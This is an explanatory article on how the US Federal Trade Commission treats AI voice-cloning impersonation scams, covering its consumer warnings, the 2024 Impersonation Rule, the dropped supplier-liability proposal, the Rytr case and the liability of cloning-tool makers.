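# The FTC's stance on AI voice cloning and impersonation fraud

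## Cloned-voice scams, the FTC's warnings and the rule against impersonators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer-protection agency of the United States. It sues companies and individuals who cheat consumers, writes rules that define particular kinds of cheating, and publishes advice on how to avoid them. Since 2023, part of that work has concerned voice cloning, the use of AI to generate new speech in a person's voice from a recording of that person. The technology can help people who have lost the ability to speak, but it also lets a stranger imitate a grandson's voice in a phone call to his grandmother.

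Besides the scammer, such a call involves the maker of the cloning software, the phone company that carried the call and the service that moved the money. The FTC's legal position is strongest against the scammer, but its main rule on impersonation, in force since 1 April 2024, covers only some impostors and excludes a caller posing as a grandson.

### The call, and what the FTC tells people to do

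In a March 2023 consumer alert, the FTC said that a scammer impersonating a relative needs a short audio clip of the relative, often available on social media, and a voice-cloning program. That November, the FTC wrote that a snippet of speech is enough for a "near-perfect" clone.

The usual cloned-voice scam is the family-emergency scam, a call in which a scammer poses as a relative in trouble and asks for money at once. In the March 2023 alert, the relative is a panicked grandson who has wrecked the car and landed in jail. A longer FTC advice article, *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, describes the tactics in more detail. The scammer may know the family's names and addresses from social media or a hacked email account, or may guess them. A second speaker often poses as a lawyer, police officer or doctor to add authority and fear. The callers tell the target that the matter is urgent,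 that only she can help and that she must tell nobody. They then demand payment by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift card, all of which are hard to reverse.

These scams don't depend on AI. In another alert, the FTC describes a call to Myra from "Max", who claims to be a friend of her grandson Jon in Mexico. Max asks for $500 for Jon's bail and another $700 to get his passport back, and nobody imitates Jon. Most people check without thinking whether a caller's voice sounds right, and cloning defeats that check. The first instruction in the 2023 alert is therefore "Don't trust the voice."

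The FTC therefore advises people to hang up, or say they will call back, and then ring the relative on a number they already know to be right. If there is no answer, they should try someone else in the family, even if the caller asked for secrecy. They should treat a demand for a wire transfer, cryptocurrency or gift-card numbers as a sign of fraud. Calling back works equally well however good the clone is, because the listener doesn't have to judge the voice. For people who feel uncomfortable hanging up, the FTC suggests asking a question only the real person could answer, such as what kind of dog he has. This is weaker protection, since a scammer who has studied the family's social media may well know the answer.

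AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, passes on a better version from the fraud researcher Marti DeLiema, which is to choose a family story that only close relatives are likely to know. AARP also notes that the police never contact a family member to collect someone else's bail, which should be reason enough to hang up on the jail version of the call.

The advice is sensible and costs nothing, but it leaves all the work to the person who answers the phone, when she is least able to do it.

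### What the loss figures can and cannot show

People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, according to data that the FTC (2026) released on 15 June. Almost one in three fraud reports concerned an imposter. Reported losses were nearly $1 billion to business impersonators and about $920 million to government impersonators, which leaves roughly $1.6 billion for all other imposters, including those posing as relatives.

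These numbers come from the Consumer Sentinel Network, a database that combines consumers' reports to the FTC with reports from nearly 180 other sources. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress in March, breaks down the 2025 reports by type of fraud, payment method and contact method. None of these breakdowns has a category for AI, so they don't separate calls that use a cloned voice from calls in which a person imitates the voice.

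The figures cannot show how many of the roughly one million imposter reports in 2025 involved a cloned voice, or how much of the growth since 2020 is due to cloning. The growth alone is weak evidence, because reported losses to fraud of all kinds rose faster than losses to imposters, by nearly 430% over the same period. Investment scams made up about half of the total losses in 2025. Scammers most often made contact by text message, not phone call.

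Adding a box for AI to the complaint form would be of limited help because victims usually cannot tell whether a voice was cloned. In comments under the March 2023 alert, one reader described two calls that "sounded just like my grandson". Another described a voicemail from a friend supposedly jailed in Mexico, with a metallic echo and phrases the friend never used. The voicemail sounds more like a clone. The calls might have used one too, or a worried listener might have mistaken a stranger on a bad line for the grandson. Finding out would require a recording or access to the scammer's computer.

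Many victims also never report fraud. The FTC's testimony cites a 2021 study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. Allowing for this underreporting, the FTC estimated that fraud of all kinds may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, against a little over $12 billion in reported losses. The $3.5 billion is best read as a minimum for imposter scams in general, and the FTC's data provide no separate figure for those using cloned voices.

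### Why the FTC wanted a rule

Impersonating someone to get money was illegal long before 2024. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Deception here means misleading reasonable people, or being likely to, about something that matters to their decisions. Pretending to be from the tax office easily meets that test, but the FTC had difficulty getting the money back.

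For about 40 years the FTC used section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction, to win money for victims as well. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) does not authorize such awards. The FTC could still ask a judge to stop a scheme, but to recover money it had to take a longer route, which it described in the Federal Register (2024) when it published the new rule. It must first obtain a final cease-and-desist order, and the order may not become final until the appeals are over. Then it must bring a second case, in federal court, and prove that the conduct was fraudulent or dishonest. Against a con man, the delay is a bigger obstacle than the proof, because the money has probably gone by the time the second case begins.

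A specific rule lets the FTC go straight to federal court to seek redress (money for injured consumers) from anyone who breaks it, without showing what the violator knew. The FTC can also seek civil penalties, but for those it must show that the violator had actual knowledge, or knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", that the act was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it.

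The maximum penalty has been $53,088 per violation since 17 January 2025, according to the National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). The amount normally rises with inflation each year, but it did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had kept statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data needed for the adjustment. The White House Office of Management and Budget therefore told agencies to keep using the old amounts (*Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

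### What the Impersonation Rule forbids

The Impersonation Rule (16 CFR Part 461) consists of a few definitions and two almost identically worded prohibitions, one for government and one for business. According to CustomsMobile's online copy of the regulation, *Impersonation of government prohibited* (2024), the government prohibition makes it unlawful to pose falsely as a government body or one of its officers, or to misrepresent an affiliation with one, including by falsely claiming endorsement or sponsorship. The definitions in that copy are broad. "Government" includes state, local and tribal bodies, "business" includes non-profits, and "officer" includes ordinary employees and agents.

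The ban on false affiliation covers people who imply a government connection without stating it. The FTC gives the example of a caller who says "I'm calling from the Clerk's Office" and lets the listener conclude that the call is from a court.

Both prohibitions apply only where the pretence is material, which the Rule defines as likely to affect a person's choice of, or conduct regarding, goods or services. The FTC added this limit late in the process. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the only commenter that urged the FTC not to finalise the Rule, had argued that the draft, read literally, would outlaw going to a Halloween party dressed as an FTC commissioner. The FTC responded by requiring materiality and a link to commerce, so that the Rule does not cover costumes, parody and political speech. It rejected a request from an industry group that fights online abuse to require criminal-style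 intent.

Neither prohibition mentions any technology. The Federal Register notice lists a dozen examples of conduct the Rule covers, including phone calls, letters with fake seals, lookalike web addresses and misleading search advertisements. The FTC called the list illustrative and declined to lengthen it. In a footnote, it cited voice cloning, then relatively new, as a reason to leave the list open. A scammer who clones a real tax official's voice therefore breaks the Rule in the same way as one who uses his own voice and a false name.

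### A bail call for $9,000

Suppose a scammer clones the voice of a student called Daniel from a video clip and rings his grandmother. Posing as Daniel, the scammer says he has crashed the car, is in jail and needs $9,000 for bail. She sends the money in cryptocurrency.

The Rule does not apply if Daniel's is the only voice on the line, because he is a private person and does not claim to speak for a government body or a business. This is true however good the clone is, and even though the lie is deliberate and is the whole reason she pays. The FTC knew about this gap. In 2022 it had asked the public whether the Rule should extend to romance and grandparent scams, and all six commenters who addressed the question said it should. The agency left the matter to a separate proposal on impersonating individuals, which it published on the same day as the final Rule.

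Now suppose that after half a minute Daniel's voice says "here's the officer", and a second speaker introduces himself as a sergeant with the county police, names the sum and explains how to pay. The Rule now applies because the second speaker is falsely posing as an officer of a local government, whether his voice is synthetic or the scammer's own. Impersonating the grandson still doesn't violate the Rule by itself, even though it did most to persuade the grandparent. If the second speaker claimed to be a lawyer at a real firm instead, the part of the Rule on impersonating businesses would apply.

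A defendant could object that bail is neither a good nor a service, and that the definition of "materially" covers only goods and services. The objection looks weak. The FTC wrote that impersonation with no bearing on "a commercial transaction" is outside the Rule, but the cases it had in mind were costumes and political speech, and its list of covered conduct begins with calling someone while posing as a government officer. Still, the Rule would apply more clearly to a fake lawyer demanding a fee than to a fake sergeant demanding bail.

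In the first version of the call, Section 5 still covers the scammer because the pretence is deceptive, and the FTC can ask a court to stop it. But the FTC would need two proceedings to get the grandmother's $9,000 back, and it could not seek the Rule's civil penalties. In the second version, the FTC can sue once, in federal court, for both the $9,000 and a penalty of up to $53,088.

The FTC's November 2023 alert also warned of scammers who clone a chief executive's voice to trick an employee into paying a fake invoice. The Rule covers that call because an executive counts as an officer of a business. It does not cover a call that clones a grandson's voice, even if the scammer uses the same program and a clip of the same length.

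### Enforcement since April 2024

In April 2025, the FTC reported that it had brought five cases in the Rule's first year and shut down 13 websites that were impersonating the agency. By June 2026 it counted a dozen enforcement actions and more than $70 million in redress. *Fake FTC Websites Target Unsuspecting Consumers* (Mendoza, 2026) reports the latest totals, from the agency's announcement of 29 October 2026, as 14 enforcement actions, more than $80 million in redress and 19 fake FTC sites removed. Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026) gives the same figures for redress and websites. The sites had names such as FTC-Complaints.org, and the agency got them removed by notifying the companies that register domain names, which is much quicker than a lawsuit.

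The $80 million matters to the victims in those cases, but it is small compared with reported losses. People reported losing about $1.9 billion in 2025 to business and government impersonators, the two groups the Rule covers, so two and a half years of redress equals roughly 4% of one year's reported losses.

The first case under the Rule, in the FTC's own list of its imposter actions, was against a student-loan debt-relief scheme. For 2025 the agency names five defendants:

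- American Tax Service, over a scheme that impersonated the tax authorities
- MediaAlpha, over government impersonation to sell health insurance
- Click Profit, over a money-making scheme that impersonated businesses
- Blackstone Legal, over the collection of debts that did not exist
- Accelerated Debt Settlement, over debt relief aimed at older adults

In April 2026 the FTC added Innovative Partners, which it accuses of posing as the government and large insurers to sell health plans. On 22 October the FTC (2026) announced a suit over another government-impersonation scheme, this one involving deceptive advertisements and fake reviews.

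None of these cases, as the FTC describes them, involved a cloned voice or a family-emergency scam. Most of the defendants were selling something and pretended to be an official body or a known company to do so. The FTC has also brought cases about AI, but the ones it described to Congress in March 2026 were against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do. In that testimony, the FTC mentioned voice cloning only in connection with the Voice Cloning Challenge, a prize contest for defences against it.

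Two likely reasons for the absence of such cases are the gap in the Rule and the fact that many scammers work from abroad. The FTC told Congress that the risk of a civil suit will not always deter people already willing to commit crimes, that gathering evidence in other countries is slow and expensive, and that many countries refuse to enforce judgments involving civil penalties. The agency has therefore made it a top priority to pursue American companies that unlawfully help foreign schemes. It told Congress that focusing on scammers' access to US payment systems and communication networks was particularly efficient, and it did not mention the makers of cloning software.

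## The 2024 proposal to protect individuals and hold suppliers of tools liable

On 1 March 2024, the day it published the final Impersonation Rule, the FTC proposed extending it in a supplemental notice (Federal Register, 2024). Proposed § 461.4 would make it unlawful to pose as a private individual, such as a grandson in jail. Proposed § 461.5 would make companies liable for supplying goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, impostors will use. Consumer groups and most of the technology industry supported protecting individuals but disagreed about holding suppliers liable, and the FTC dropped § 461.5 before the end of the year.

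### Posing as an individual

Proposed § 461.4 would extend the existing bans on false posing and false affiliation to individuals, with the same requirement that the misrepresentation be material and affect commerce. The proposal defines an "individual" as any person or party, "real or fictitious", that is not a government or a business, so the term includes both a real grandson and an invented boyfriend on a dating site. In a footnote, the FTC confirmed that the provision covers voice cloning used to impersonate individuals. If a scammer cloned Daniel's voice to get $9,000 in bail money from his grandmother, the FTC could sue for a refund and a penalty even if the scammer impersonated no one else.

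Most of the money at stake is in romance scams, to which people reported losing about $4.98 billion between 2019 and 2023, compared with about $339 million to impostors posing as family or friends. Cloning matters more for the family scams because, as Brookman and Gedye (2024) pointed out in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, a scammer posing as a relative needs a particular voice, unlike one posing as a bank employee. They collected accounts from Consumer Reports members, including a man who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence but fell for a caller who sounded like his nephew and knew details about the family.

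### Where the supplier provision came from

The FTC first proposed supplier liability in October 2022, in its draft of the original Rule. The draft prohibited providing the "means and instrumentalities" for impersonating a government or business, and did not require suppliers to know about the impersonation. Most of the 22 commenters who addressed this provision liked the idea but wanted changes, and several warned that the wording could make companies strictly liable for fraud they were unaware of. NetChoice (2022), a trade association for online businesses, worried that platforms that allow anonymous posting might have to collect more data about their users to protect themselves.

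The FTC left the provision out of the final Rule to analyze it further, then brought it back in the supplemental notice with the words "knowledge or reason to know". A supplier has reason to know something when the facts it has would lead a reasonable person to infer it, even if the supplier never does. USTelecom, which represents broadband companies, had proposed a similar standard, "knowledge or reason to expect", and the intellectual property section of the American Bar Association had proposed "knew or should have known". NCTA, the cable industry's association, had wanted the FTC to have to prove actual knowledge and show that the goods supplied were themselves deceptive.

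Congress has authorised the FTC to pursue those who assist fraudulent telemarketers, but the FTC acknowledged that it has no such power under the sections of the FTC Act behind the Impersonation Rule. To hold suppliers liable, it relied instead on means-and-instrumentalities liability, under which someone who supplies the means of a deception directly violates the Act. In *C. Howard Hunt Pen Co. v. FTC* (1952), an appeals court applied this to a manufacturer that had put false markings on pen points for other firms to sell. In *Shell Oil* (1999), the FTC applied it to a party that passes on a misleading claim that it knows or should expect could deceive the public.

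A falsely marked pen is deceptive before anyone sells it, but with a voice-cloning tool the deception begins when a user chooses whose voice to copy and what it will say. The FTC maintained that § 461.5 would not change which conduct is legal, and would only add civil penalties and a faster route to refunds. That claim is wrong for most cloning tools if courts read the old cases as covering only suppliers who pass on a falsehood.

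### The case for liability

In February 2024, Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, explained the proposal's purpose in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024), which Commissioners Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya joined. She gave the example of a developer whose software is designed to generate deepfakes of tax officials. The developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that scammers would use the software to deceive people about their taxes. Khan argued that the companies best placed to stop unlawful uses of their tools should answer for those uses, which would "align responsibility with capability and control".

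Her example is an easy one because few people have a legitimate use for a tool that impersonates tax officials. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, made a broader argument with five consumer organisations. EPIC (2024) argued that scammers themselves are mostly out of reach because they hide behind chains of intermediaries, work from abroad and often have no money left to recover. Some of the people who make the calls are trafficking victims working under threat, and a civil penalty will not deter them or the criminals holding them. Suppliers, by contrast, are often gatekeepers that profit from the scammers' business and can refuse it.

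EPIC therefore argued that liability should begin before a supplier has actual knowledge of fraud. A supplier should be liable if it fails to act after receiving notice of fraud, when it holds data from which it should have detected the fraud, or when it has another reason to suspect it. Brookman and Gedye added that an actual-knowledge test would reward companies for never gathering evidence of fraud, since they could then avoid liability.

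Brookman and Gedye also criticized § 461.5 for not specifying what a company must do when it knows, as phone companies do, that fraudsters use its services. They proposed that suppliers that know or have reason to know of such use should have to take reasonable measures, judged partly by whether the measures do consumers more good than harm. For voice cloning, they suggested that the FTC recommend safeguards that make it difficult to copy someone's voice without consent.

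### The case against

The technology-policy think tank TechFreedom made the most direct objection (Szóka and Jung, 2024, *Comments of TechFreedom*). Because scams using generative AI are common and widely reported, it said, every developer arguably already has reason to know that its product can be used for impersonation. On that reading, § 461.5 would apply to everyone who offers generative AI to the public. Developers would have to vet their customers as banks do, at a cost only the largest could bear.

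EPIC, which supported the provision, wrote in a footnote that the FTC might treat companies offering generative AI as "presumptively on notice of fraudulent activity" because their products are so risky. The FTC had not adopted that view, but the text of § 461.5 did not rule it out.

Trade associations made similar complaints. TechNet (2024), which represents technology executives, objected that the FTC had not defined "reason to know", which would let it second-guess a company's precautions after the fact and seek penalties. SIIA (2024), the software industry's association, argued that the proposal included the indirect liability that the FTC admitted it could not impose. Grossman and Johnson (2024), in *Comments of the Consumer Technology Association*, compared cloning tools to video recorders. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for customers who used its recorders to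 infringe copyright, because the machines had substantial lawful uses.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in many AI companies, disputed the FTC's claim that the proposal would impose no compliance costs. It also proposed adding a sentence to the rule stating that suppliers need not investigate everyone who might use their products. Szóka and Jung endorsed this addition.

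Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two digital-rights groups, took a middle position, supporting § 461.5 on condition that the FTC define its knowledge standard narrowly. They wanted the standard to require specific knowledge of unlawful use, or wilful ignorance of it (Public Knowledge and Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2024). A company would not be liable merely for knowing that people might misuse its tool, but it could be liable if it kept serving a user it knew to be an impostor.

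The proposals differ most over a general-purpose cloning service. Suppose such a service knows from the news that scammers clone voices, and has ignored repeated complaints that one of its users is making fake bail calls. The table shows how each proposal would probably treat those two facts.

| Proposal | General awareness of scams | Ignored complaints about one account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTC's § 461.5 | Unclear | Liable |
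| Brookman and Gedye | Liable if it has reason to know and takes no reasonable measures | Liable |
| Public Knowledge and Electronic Frontier Foundation | Not liable | Liable |
| Szóka and Jung | Not liable | Liable if it knew or consciously avoided knowing |
| TechNet; Grossman and Johnson | Not liable | Not liable unless the tool is designed to deceive |

The trade associations' redrafts would narrow the provision too much. They would limit it to goods designed or intended to deceive, so a company could keep selling to a known scammer as long as its software also had legitimate uses. The digital-rights groups' version would have prevented that without exposing every developer to liability.

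### What a supplier can know

A company that hosts a voice-cloning tool on its own servers can log the recording a customer uploads, the words the customer types and the account that pays. If a grandmother complains about a fake call from her grandson, the company can look for the matching audio. Detecting fraud is still difficult, because a script in which a grandson begs for bail might belong to a radio play. But a complaint about a particular account gives the company something specific to check.

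TechNet warned that a "reason to know" standard could penalise companies that monitor for misuse, because monitoring would expose them to liability. The actual knowledge standard that TechNet preferred has the same problem, because a company that finds fraud by monitoring gains knowledge that a competitor can avoid by not looking. The duty to take reasonable measures that Brookman and Gedye proposed handles this better, because a company could cite its monitoring as a defence.

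The maker of an open-weight tool cannot see what users do after release or cut them off, because anyone can download the model's files and run them. It may learn of a scam from the news or the police, but usually too late to do anything about that copy. Whether it had reason to know of the fraud would therefore depend mainly on what it could foresee at release. If general awareness of fraud were enough, publishing a capable cloning model might itself break the rule, but if the FTC had to prove knowledge of a particular scammer, the maker would almost never be liable.

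The commenters said little about this problem. EPIC, TechNet, Szóka and Jung, and the two digital-rights groups did not discuss open-source or open-weight models. Engine (2024), which represents startups, came close when it wrote that suppliers have "limited, if any, visibility into and control over" products once they are widely available. But Engine was writing about technology companies in general, and its examples were dating sites and social media.

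The National Consumers League (2024) and six other groups asked the FTC to state that § 461.5 applied both to developers, who design and train models, and to deployers, who run the services people use. They expected developers to respond by restricting how their models could be used. Read literally, the request covers developers who release open weights, but the groups did not explain how restrictions would keep working when a scammer runs the model on their own computer and may be able to remove them.

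The damage to open development is thus a reasonable inference from the general objections. Andreessen Horowitz's sentence about not investigating users would have mattered most to open-weight developers, who cannot practically vet everyone who obtains a copy of their models.

### Whose content is a cloned voice?

Section 230 is the US law that shields online services from being treated as the publisher of content supplied by others. It may protect a company that runs a voice-cloning tool if the cloned voice counts as the user's content, but it does not apply if the company helped create the content, even in part.

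Szóka and Jung describe both readings. Under the broad reading, a chatbot resembles a search engine because it responds to a user's prompt by recombining text that other people wrote. Under the narrow reading, the provider of a generative system is partly responsible for its output because the system produces material that nobody had written before. Courts have tended to ask whether a service made a "material contribution" to what was unlawful, a test from a 2008 federal appeals court case about Roommates.com. The site was protected from liability for what users wrote in an open comment box, but not for its own questions about characteristics protected by housing law.

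Voice cloning is a hard case for the broad reading. In a fake bail call, the scammer supplies the words and a sample of the grandson's voice, but the software produces speech that the grandson never said, and the listener is fooled because it sounds like him. Szóka and Jung conceded that audio and video deepfakes may fall outside Section 230 in some cases. The tool's maker could still reply that its software reads any text aloud in the same way and, much like the open comment box, does nothing to encourage fraud. That reply is weaker if the company advertises its product for impersonating people.

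EPIC thought that makers of generative AI were unlikely to have immunity under Section 230 where their tools materially contribute to the unlawful content. It also argued that Section 230 does not excuse a company from its own duty to avoid causing harm. It still expected legal challenges, and asked the FTC to make clear that the rule would remain in force for other companies if a court blocked it for one. TechNet wanted the FTC to declare that the rule did not affect Section 230.

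No court had settled the question when these groups wrote in April 2024. That uncertainty was a good reason to expect litigation but not to abandon § 461.5 altogether, because the provision also covered payment companies and sellers of fake badges, whose liability need not depend on publishing anyone's speech.

### Would liability stop scams?

In the supplemental notice, the FTC cited a 2017 review by Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary of research on criminal deterrence. They found stronger evidence that people respond to the risk of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. This gives some support to pursuing suppliers, because a company with an office and a bank account in the United States is easier to catch, and has more to lose, than an anonymous caller abroad.

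The effect of supplier liability on fraud depends on what scammers do when a supplier turns them away. EPIC drew its main evidence from robocalls, where it said pressure on phone companies had worked better than pursuing callers. But a robocall has to pass through a phone company to reach its target, whereas a scammer refused by one cloning service can try another in a different country or run an open-weight model on their own computer. Liability would probably stop some careless or inexperienced scammers and make careless services improve, but it would do much less against an organised group with its own software.

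The evidence that liability would discourage lawful uses is no better. Grossman and Johnson warned that it could discourage tools that preserve the voices of people with ALS, a disease that can take away the ability to speak. TechNet predicted that companies might refuse access to any product that could imitate a person. Neither estimated how many lawful uses would disappear. Brookman and Gedye noted that OpenAI and Microsoft had already developed cloning tools and not released them publicly, with OpenAI citing concerns about misuse. These large companies were holding back without § 461.5, so the provision would have mainly affected less cautious ones. But a small company serving patients might also reasonably have abandoned its product, given penalties of more than $50,000 per violation and no definition of "reason to know".

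The FTC could have reduced that risk by listing precautions that would satisfy the rule, such as checking consent and acting on complaints, but it withdrew the provision.

### The FTC drops supplier liability

Under the FTC Act, people with an interest in a proposed rule may ask for an informal hearing, and the FTC must allow cross-examination if there are disputed facts that it needs to resolve. Six organisations asked for a hearing on the supplemental notice: Andreessen Horowitz, TechFreedom, TechNet, SIIA, the Consumer Technology Association and the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. All six listed factual disputes, all of which concerned § 461.5. The Abundance Institute, for instance, argued that the FTC's evidence included no case of a supplier passing on a false representation.

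On 26 December, while Khan was still chair, the FTC announced in the Federal Register (2024) that it would not proceed with § 461.5 "at this time" and that the hearing on 17 January 2025 would deal only with impersonating individuals. All the disputes concerned § 461.5, so no issues remained for cross-examination.

The FTC gave no reason beyond "further consideration". Timing may have been a factor. A new president would take office three days after the hearing, and a contested hearing on AI liability could have delayed the protection for individuals. The FTC did not accept the critics' legal arguments, and the phrase "at this time" left it free to return to the idea.

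The protection for individuals had much wider support. Andreessen Horowitz and SIIA backed it, and the Consumer Technology Association's main condition was that the FTC narrow § 461.5. EPIC's *Consumer Advocates Written Testimony* (2025) for the hearing cited a survey of 3,000 adults, publicised by a British bank, in which more than a quarter reported that a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year. That figure depends on respondents' own judgement of which voices were cloned. 8% of respondents said they would send money to a friend or relative who asked for it, even if the call seemed strange.

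The status of § 461.4 in late 2026 is unclear. The FTC set no date for a decision in its December 2024 notice, and the cases it has since named under the Rule mainly concern fake officials and fake companies, not fake relatives. This suggests that the protection for individuals is still a proposal, although it faced little organised opposition once the FTC separated it from liability for suppliers.

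## How far the FTC reaches makers of open and closed tools today

Without § 461.5, the FTC has two main ways to act against the maker of a cloning tool. It can argue that the maker itself broke Section 5 or, where the scammers are telemarketers, that the maker knowingly helped them. Both arguments work best against a company that keeps serving a customer it has good reason to think is a scammer. They are weak against a developer that publishes a model's weights and has no further contact with its users.

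### The 2023 warning and the Rytr case

The FTC used to take a broader view. In March 2023 it published a post for businesses by Michael Atleson, one of its attorneys, titled "Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones: AI deception for sale". Atleson wrote that the FTC Act can apply to anyone who makes, sells or uses a tool "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its intended or only purpose. He told companies to consider foreseeable misuse before releasing a product, and whether the risks were too high to offer it at all. He wrote that warning customers against misuse would not be enough, and that safeguards had to be durable and built in, not optional features that others could remove.

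A staff post isn't binding, but in September 2024 the FTC put a similar theory into a formal complaint against Rytr, which sells an AI writing service with a function that wrote customer reviews. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* quotes the complaint as alleging that these reviews contained specific details with "no relation to the user's input". According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and that the function's "likely only use" was to produce fake ones.

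The FTC's complaint alleged in two counts that Rytr had supplied the means and instrumentalities for deceiving consumers, and that offering such a service was an unfair practice. Rytr settled, and on 16 December 2024 the FTC approved an order banning it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Ten days later the agency dropped § 461.5.

Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the Rytr order. Ferguson argued that the FTC's theory would equally condemn makers of pencils, printers and smartphones, since people can write false advertisements with those too. The comparison is weak because Rytr's own system wrote each review, whereas a pencil maker never sees what its customers write. His complaint about the evidence was better, since the FTC had not identified a single false review that a Rytr customer had published.

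Ferguson became chair in January 2025. That December the agency, by then down to Ferguson and one other commissioner, cancelled the order with Rytr's consent. It acted under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the plan. According to Mondaq, the FTC appears to have reopened and set aside a final order on its own initiative only once or twice before in twenty years.

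### What a maker has to know

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which ended the Rytr case, is also the best guide to when the present commissioners would hold a toolmaker liable. It accepts means-and-instrumentalities liability in at least these situations:

- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive. A product with a legitimate use that helps consumers does not qualify.
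- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the person it supplies will use the product to violate Section 5.

Trade associations attacked the phrase "reason to know" in § 461.5, but Ferguson's FTC kept it as a correct statement of existing law. The agency therefore still had the standard after it withdrew the provision, but it lost the civil penalties and the quicker route to refunds.

In the order, though, the FTC reads the standard narrowly. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The FTC held that this was not enough, because the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that those users were deceiving anyone. The knowledge has to concern particular customers, much as Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had wanted for § 461.5.

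None of this has the authority of a court ruling, and a later commission could change position again. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter to the agency, counted just thirteen consumer-protection cases involving AI on the FTC's website in March, none of which appeared to have ended in a decision on the merits. Anyone predicting how a judge would treat a cloning tool has to work from decades-old cases about physical goods and the FTC's changing position on Rytr.

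The Telemarketing Sales Rule gives the FTC a stronger legal basis where it applies. It forbids giving "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that they are breaking the rule's main provisions. The FTC has used this ban against internet phone companies that carried illegal robocalls, and it can seek civil penalties. But conscious avoidance is harder to prove than reason to know. The rule covers a company that saw signs of fraud and chose not to look further, but probably not one that missed them through carelessness.

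The rule may also not cover family-emergency scams. It defines telemarketing as a campaign of calls to sell goods or services or to raise charitable donations. A robocall that uses a celebrity's cloned voice to sell health insurance clearly fits that definition. But a caller who poses as a grandson and asks for bail money isn't selling anything, so a company that helped him could argue that the rule doesn't apply to the call.

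### A hosted tool that checks consent

Suppose a cloning service requires each speaker to read a consent statement aloud before it copies the voice. The service has many honest uses, so it is not inherently deceptive, and it doesn't supply its customers with false claims. The FTC would need to show what the company knew about a particular customer.

If a victim's family sends a voice-cloning company a recording of a fake bail call, and the company traces it to an account but leaves the account open, the FTC has a good case under Section 5. The consent check would not be a defence. The law on cloning tools is about as clear here as it gets, because even the commissioners who threw out the Rytr complaint accept that a supplier can't keep equipping someone it knows will deceive people.

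It is less clear how much the company must notice without a complaint. A thousand product reviews could all be honest first drafts, but it is much harder to explain why one account would have the same plea for bail read out in forty cloned voices. In that case, a court might well find that the company had reason to know. This is an inference, because no court has decided whether an AI company is responsible for what it could have found in logs that nobody read.

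Many services have done little to check consent. In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Its researchers could clone a voice from publicly available audio with four of them, from ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify. Those four had no technical means of confirming that the speaker had agreed. They relied on the customer to tick a box or make a similar declaration, so a scammer could get past their consent rules by lying. The other two, from Descript and Resemble AI, had more obstacles in place. Six products are too few to estimate a rate for the industry, and the companies may have changed their practices since.

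A missing consent check would not make a company liable under the means-and-instrumentalities reasoning in the Rytr order, because the company still wouldn't know which customers are scammers. The FTC would do better to argue that omitting the check is unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC later decided that the Rytr complaint failed this test, partly because it showed no likely injury. In a voice-cloning case, the FTC could show injury by citing victims who lost their savings.

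*FTC v. Neovi* (2010), which the Rytr order does not discuss, is also a helpful precedent. Neovi ran a website, Qchex, where customers could create and send cheques without proving they had authority over the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw on other people's accounts. A federal appeals court held Neovi liable for an unfair practice, even though the fraudsters typed in the false details. A service that copies a voice without checking the customer's right to it looks rather similar.

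The analogy has weaknesses. Neovi produced and delivered the cheques itself, and carried on despite many complaints. An unauthorised cheque also has no use except taking money, whereas a voice cloned without permission might be used in a parody. Still, the FTC could probably bring a respectable case against a hosted service that skipped consent checks and kept receiving reports of fraud. The present commissioners may not want to. In the Rytr order they wrote that consumers benefit from new tools even though almost all tools have illegal uses.

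### A hosted tool sold for fooling people

Marketing can be evidence of the knowledge that is missing in the case of an ordinary service. A company that advertises its clones as a way to get past a bank's voice check has reason to know what customers who answer the advertisement will do. If the tool also has no honest use, the FTC could call it inherently deceptive, even if the company had never heard of a particular victim.

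A tool's lawful uses might not protect such a company from liability. In his Rytr dissent, Ferguson quoted *MGM v. Grokster*, a 2005 copyright case in which the Supreme Court held that file-sharing companies could be liable for promoting their software as a means of infringement, even though it also had lawful uses. *Grokster* does not govern the FTC Act, but it counters the argument that trade groups drew from the Sony video-recorder case, at least where the seller encourages the illegal use.

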